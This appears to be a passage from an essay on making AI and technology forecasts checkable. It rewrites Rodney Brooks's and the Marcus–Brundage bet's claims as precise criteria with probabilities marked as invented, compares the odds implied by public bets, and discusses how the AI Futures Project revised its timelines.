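| Baseline for the product (invented) | A 3% chance in each year from 2027, which comes to 9%, 24% and 35% for the same three dates |
| Judge | A named roboticist with no stake in a robot maker, and a named successor |
| Review | Every 1 January, with a list of any changes to the entry |

The test requires abilities that Brooks found missing from humanoid robots in January 2026. He also complained that robots in company videos gripped things painfully slowly, and that people remotely controlled the robots in every live demonstration. The test's time limit and ban on remote control address those complaints.

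On these figures, NET 2030 has a 97% chance of being right and BY 2040 a 60% chance. That gives a 57% chance that the hands arrive within Brooks's window and a 35% chance that they arrive between 2041 and 2100. In the original entry, both dates look equally firm, apart from the words "(I hope!)".

The baseline shows which dates will be informative. The forecaster and the rival almost agree about 2035, at 25% and 24%, so the result on that date will reveal little about which of them forecasts better. They disagree much more about 2040.

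Brooks may have meant a different hand, and only he could say. That is a reason to write the criteria on the day of the prediction, while the forecaster can still correct them without knowing the outcome.

### A software claim, rewritten

Marcus and Brundage's bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* covers ten tasks. One requires AI to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language specification or by talking to a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count.

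Testing can't prove that a large program has no bugs, so a strict judge could reject any program. "Reliably" doesn't specify how often the AI has to succeed. The version below replaces both words with things people can count. The probabilities are again invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system on public sale passes the test |
| Test | After the system's release, 20 people who can't program each describe a new program they want. The system builds all 20. Two professional testers spend a week on each, and find no serious fault in at least 18 |
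| Serious fault | One that loses data, gives a wrong result or stops a requested feature from working |
| Size and cost | At least 10,000 lines of the system's own code per program, leaving out comments and tests, for at most $50,000 of computing |
| Counts | Several AI agents sharing the work; asking the customer questions; using standard libraries for routine jobs |
| Doesn't count | A person repairing the code; a copy or translation of an existing program; a company picking the best of many attempts by hand |
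| Probability (invented) | 40% by the end of 2027, 75% by the end of 2029, 2% for "not by the end of 2100" |
| Baseline | The pass rate keeps rising as fast as it did over the previous year |
| Judge | A named software engineer who works for no AI company, and a named deputy |
| Review | Every 1 January, using the leading system on sale the day before |

A sceptic with these beliefs could write "NET 2028, 60% sure". The limit of $50,000 per program comes to $1 million for all 20, which equals the bet's suggested computing budget for each task.

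For this entry, a forecaster should have to beat someone who assumes that the recent trend continues, not just the status quo forecaster, because coding systems have been improving fast. In mid-January, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published predictions for the year, including one about the length of software tasks that AI could complete. By early March, that prediction already looked too cautious.

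The test has no past results in its first year, so the baseline could be a probability from an AI forecasting system. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that such systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But both the systems and the human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

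### Bets and the odds they reveal

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, announced their bet on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Marcus is in effect betting that AI will be able to do eight of the tasks no earlier than 2028.

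The bet groups the tasks by difficulty. Ordinary adults might manage four: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and learning a new video game. Two need an expert's ability: writing legal briefs and bug-free code. The remaining four are writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

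Both men must agree on the judges, who have wide discretion and can take months to decide. The judges must decide whether a task was feasible at a modest cost, even if nobody had built a system to do it. This prevents Marcus from winning merely because a task had no commercial value, but the judges may have to rule on a capability that nobody has demonstrated.

The odds of a bet also suggest a limit on how likely each side thinks the outcome is. Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so at face value the bet favours him only if the chance of AI completing eight tasks is above 20,000/22,000, or 91%, and favours Marcus if it is lower. Marcus's acceptance therefore shows only that he is at least 9% sure of NET 2028, and the two men later added a note telling readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They have also pledged to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up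 only the choice of charity.

The table shows the same calculation for the growth bet and for Remmelt and Abramovitch's bet on an AI market crash (*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, 2025). The calculation assumes that people accept only bets they expect to gain from.

| Event | Stake on the event | Stake against it | Break-even chance | Least confidence that the doubters reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
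| Eight of ten AI tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 15% growth by the end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | 80% |
| AI market crash by the end of 2026 | $5,000 | $25,000 | 17% | 83% |

Readers can learn far more about the sceptics' confidence from the growth bet, because the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho accepted odds that would be poor for anyone less than 80% sure of NET 2034. A sceptic who wants to show high confidence through a bet has to put up most of the money. Even then, someone who is 99% sure may accept the same odds as someone who is 81% sure, so bettors should also publish their probabilities.

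In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. At the end of that year, a year into the bet, Marcus was unsure of the score, even though he had written the terms with Brundage. He wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any".

His count is now out of date. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence reported that AI systems had achieved perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They had also found proofs or counterexamples, verified by formal proof checkers, for more than a dozen open questions. This suggests that the proof-conversion task is within reach. The evidence on games is mixed. Anthropic's model Fable finished an old Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but agents playing the newer *Slay the Spire 2* won six of ten runs at the easiest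 level and none of 21 at a harder one.

Marcus wins if AI fails any three tasks. Even if AI manages the six easier ones and the proofs, Brundage still needs it to produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery of the highest standard. Planned Obsolescence described AI agents' writing as still poor. A discovery may be more likely, but the judges would have to decide whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as "Nobel-caliber" science, given that mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and whether people were too closely involved. The bet is still open, and Brundage's position is stronger than it was when Marcus made his count.

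The number of tasks that must succeed matters as much as the date. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one event on a list of AI milestones would happen by 1 January 2026. They would lose if two happened, whereas Marcus can still win if seven do. The prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning.

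### Forecasts that their authors revise

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revises its forecasts several times a year, whereas a bet's terms are fixed. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows how two of its forecasters changed the date by which they thought it was 50% likely that the milestone would be reached. The figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

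| Forecaster | Before the first update of 2026 | After it | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The group gave reasons for each update. In the first, these included new measurements of the length of tasks AI could complete and Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the level an Automated Coder would need.

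The November update, which brought forward the date for an AI that could replace the best human researchers, relied most on a report by the evaluator METR. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They admitted that in August even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Readers could see how surprised the group was because it had published its probabilities beforehand.

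A planner should prefer the newest forecast, because it uses the most evidence. But forecasters can also use revision to avoid ever being wrong. If the group could delete the August dates, it could claim credit for the November ones whenever those looked better. It could also revise again just before a deadline. Keeping and scoring every dated version prevents both.

Revising a forecast can also be a mistake. Brooks's rule was to leave his list alone. If he had instead moved his date for electric cars earlier during a year of unusually fast sales growth, he would have replaced a limit that now looks safe with a weaker one.

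Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a similar complaint about the November update. He had largely endorsed METR's findings, but he argues that they concern only the automation of AI research, not whether an AI that excels at research would soon outdo experts in everything else, which many people with longer timelines doubt. On this view, the report could justify an earlier date for the automated researcher without changing anyone's mind about the next step. So a forecaster who revises several numbers at once should explain which evidence changed which number.

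If forecasters have already taken account of all the evidence, nobody should be able to guess whether their next revision will move the date earlier or later. The group moved its dates earlier in all three of these updates, which may mean it was reacting too slowly, though three revisions in one year are too few to be sure.

Forecasters can also keep an original text fixed while publishing revised forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the fixed 2025 text of their *AI 2027* scenario against events. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had therefore been too fast, even as the group's newer forecasts were proving too slow. Readers could see both errors because the group kept the original text as well as the revisions.

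The group's November dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so if companies or governments slow AI down, the group can say that its forecast never applied. Before that happens, the group should define a substantial slowdown and give a second probability that accounts for the chance of one.

### Brooks's predictions for 2026 to 2035

Brooks made his five newer predictions in March 2025. His post *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* gave them all an end date of 1 January 2036. The table suggests what could refute each one.

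| Subject | What he predicts | What could refute it | Words open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The successful ones will imitate physical systems directly | A general-purpose quantum computer breaks commercial encryption | "Successful" |
| Self-driving cars | Only Waymo and Zoox will decide whether they succeed in the US | Another company runs the largest American service | "Matters" |
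| Humanoid robots | Dexterity in real use will stay "pathetic", and walking robots unsafe near people | A robot hand on sale matches a human hand; people work safely beside walking robots | "Pathetic", "new types of mechanical systems" |
| Neural computation | Several rivals to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner | One rival replaces them in most leading AI systems | "Clear winners" |
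| Language models | Models that can explain which data led to an answer will be the key to good products | People widely use good products that can't do this | "Annoying", "stupid" |

The prediction about neural computation comes closest to a date bracket, since it amounts to NET 2036 for a clear winner. The one about cars names the companies but not the result, so Brooks would be right whether Waymo served every American city or closed down, provided no other company mattered.

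In the 2026 scorecard, he notes that by late 2024 the largest number anyone had factored on a digital quantum computer had 35 bits, while the smallest commercial encryption keys have 1,024. He could have turned this into a prediction that is easy to grade, such as "No digital quantum computer will factor a 1,024-bit key before 2036." But that would be a narrower claim, because a quantum computer might prove useful for something else first.

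"Pathetic" is the hardest word to grade. Brooks wrote that dexterity "may improve markedly" in the next ten years and still be pathetic, so even great progress might not refute him. The test for robot hands above would set a limit, if he were willing to predict that no hand on sale will pass it before 2036. The date also needs fixing, because he wrote that none of the five predictions covers anything after the ten years, but this one is worded "beyond 2036".

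Either side could exploit the wording of the safety claim. If a safe walking robot appears, Brooks can argue that it uses a new type of mechanical system. But he also says that the danger rises steeply with a robot's weight and that many makers are introducing lighter robots. A light robot might be safe near people without a new type of mechanical system, which would refute his claim as written, even if the robot were too weak to help anyone out of bed.

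His own scorecard may contain a counterexample to his prediction about language models. He praises the coding assistants of 2025 for avoiding the trouble he once had with ChatGPT, but he doesn't suggest that they explain which data led to their code. They better fit the other half of his prediction, that developers will surround the models with mechanisms to control them.

These predictions are a useful guide to what Brooks thinks will hold each field back, and readers can argue with that reasoning without waiting until 2036. They are a poor basis for judging his accuracy, because he will have to decide what most of the key words mean after he knows what happened.

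### Planning for an early arrival

Planners need to know when an event first becomes likely enough to prepare for. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070, assuming that companies went as fast as they could.

Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to write rules and hire inspectors before such a system arrives. If it plans for the 50% date, it will start work in July 2028. By then, on Lifland's figures, the chance that the Automated Coder is already in use is between 10% and 50%. If it plans for the 10% date, it should have started in December 2025 and needs to start at once.

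The right date to plan for depends on how much preparing costs relative to the loss it would prevent. If preparing costs the courier firm a tenth of that loss, the firm should be ready by the date when the chance of delivery robots reaches 10%. If it costs a twentieth, the firm should be ready by the 5% date. The firm can't work out either date from "NET 2028" alone.

Planners can also ignore some disagreements between forecasters. Kokotajlo and a colleague, Brendan Halstead, both gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, but their 50% dates were 14 months apart and their 90% dates nearly 20 years apart. A regulator preparing for the 10% date would do the same thing whichever forecaster it believed.

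For some plans, the danger is that a technology comes late. Brooks expects a shortage of care workers to leave most people now aged 40 to 65 with nobody to care for them at the end of their lives. A health ministry that counts on robots to fill the gap needs the date by which they are 90% likely to have arrived, and the probability that they never will. His prediction of NET 2028 for care robots gives neither. The ministry would learn more from his remark that the real date is "much, much further away", though it would still have to guess how far.

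### Effort, experts and readers

Writing and checking full criteria takes work. Remmelt and Abramovitch wrote that it was hard to define an AI market crash, and settled for requiring two out of three measures of company revenue. Each check of the software entry above would need 40 weeks of professional testing. That much work would be impractical for all 53 dates on Brooks's list.

Writing the terms can be quick when the event is measurable. Moll proposed the growth bet on 14 August 2026, and the parties had agreed on it by 16 August. They named the official data series, explained what to do if the first figures were close to 15%, and said that later revisions wouldn't reopen the bet. They didn't choose an arbiter, which they should have done before anyone had a reason to prefer a particular one.

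The writer Freddie deBoer, an AI sceptic, chose economic measures for his own wager for a similar reason. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, he complains that fuzzy terms such as AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly". But AI might do remarkable things for years before they show up in national output, so a correct NET about growth wouldn't show that the sceptic was right about the technology.

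A lighter version will do for less important predictions. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence described ten tasks in a sentence or two each, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing five of them that year and about a 20% chance of doing the other five. Seven months later, the author graded the predictions with help from two AI models. Several results were clear. For example, AI had solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad but hadn't planned a wedding for 100 guests. Others were harder to judge. The models disagreed about whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and the author had predicted a publishable mathematics paper without saying whether the AI also had to explain its proof well. Short entries leave some results in doubt, but they still give readers probabilities to check.

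Experts may decline to forecast if a precise prediction could embarrass them. People who agree to public bets probably enjoy them more than most, so we can't tell from their bets how many others the format deters. Anonymity is one remedy, and thousands of AI researchers have given probabilities in surveys. Another is to share the work of writing the forecast. In the growth bet, Moll contributed the clause about recessions, and his opponent, the philosopher William MacAskill, contributed the one about counting only humans. A robotics professor could supply the probabilities and leave the criteria to someone who disagrees, since an opponent has the most reason to look for loopholes.

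General readers don't need to see all the terms at once. The entry on robot hands fits in a headline: "Dexterous robot hands: 3% chance before 2030, 60% by the end of 2040." The test, the exclusions and the judge's name can go underneath for the few people who want to dispute the result.
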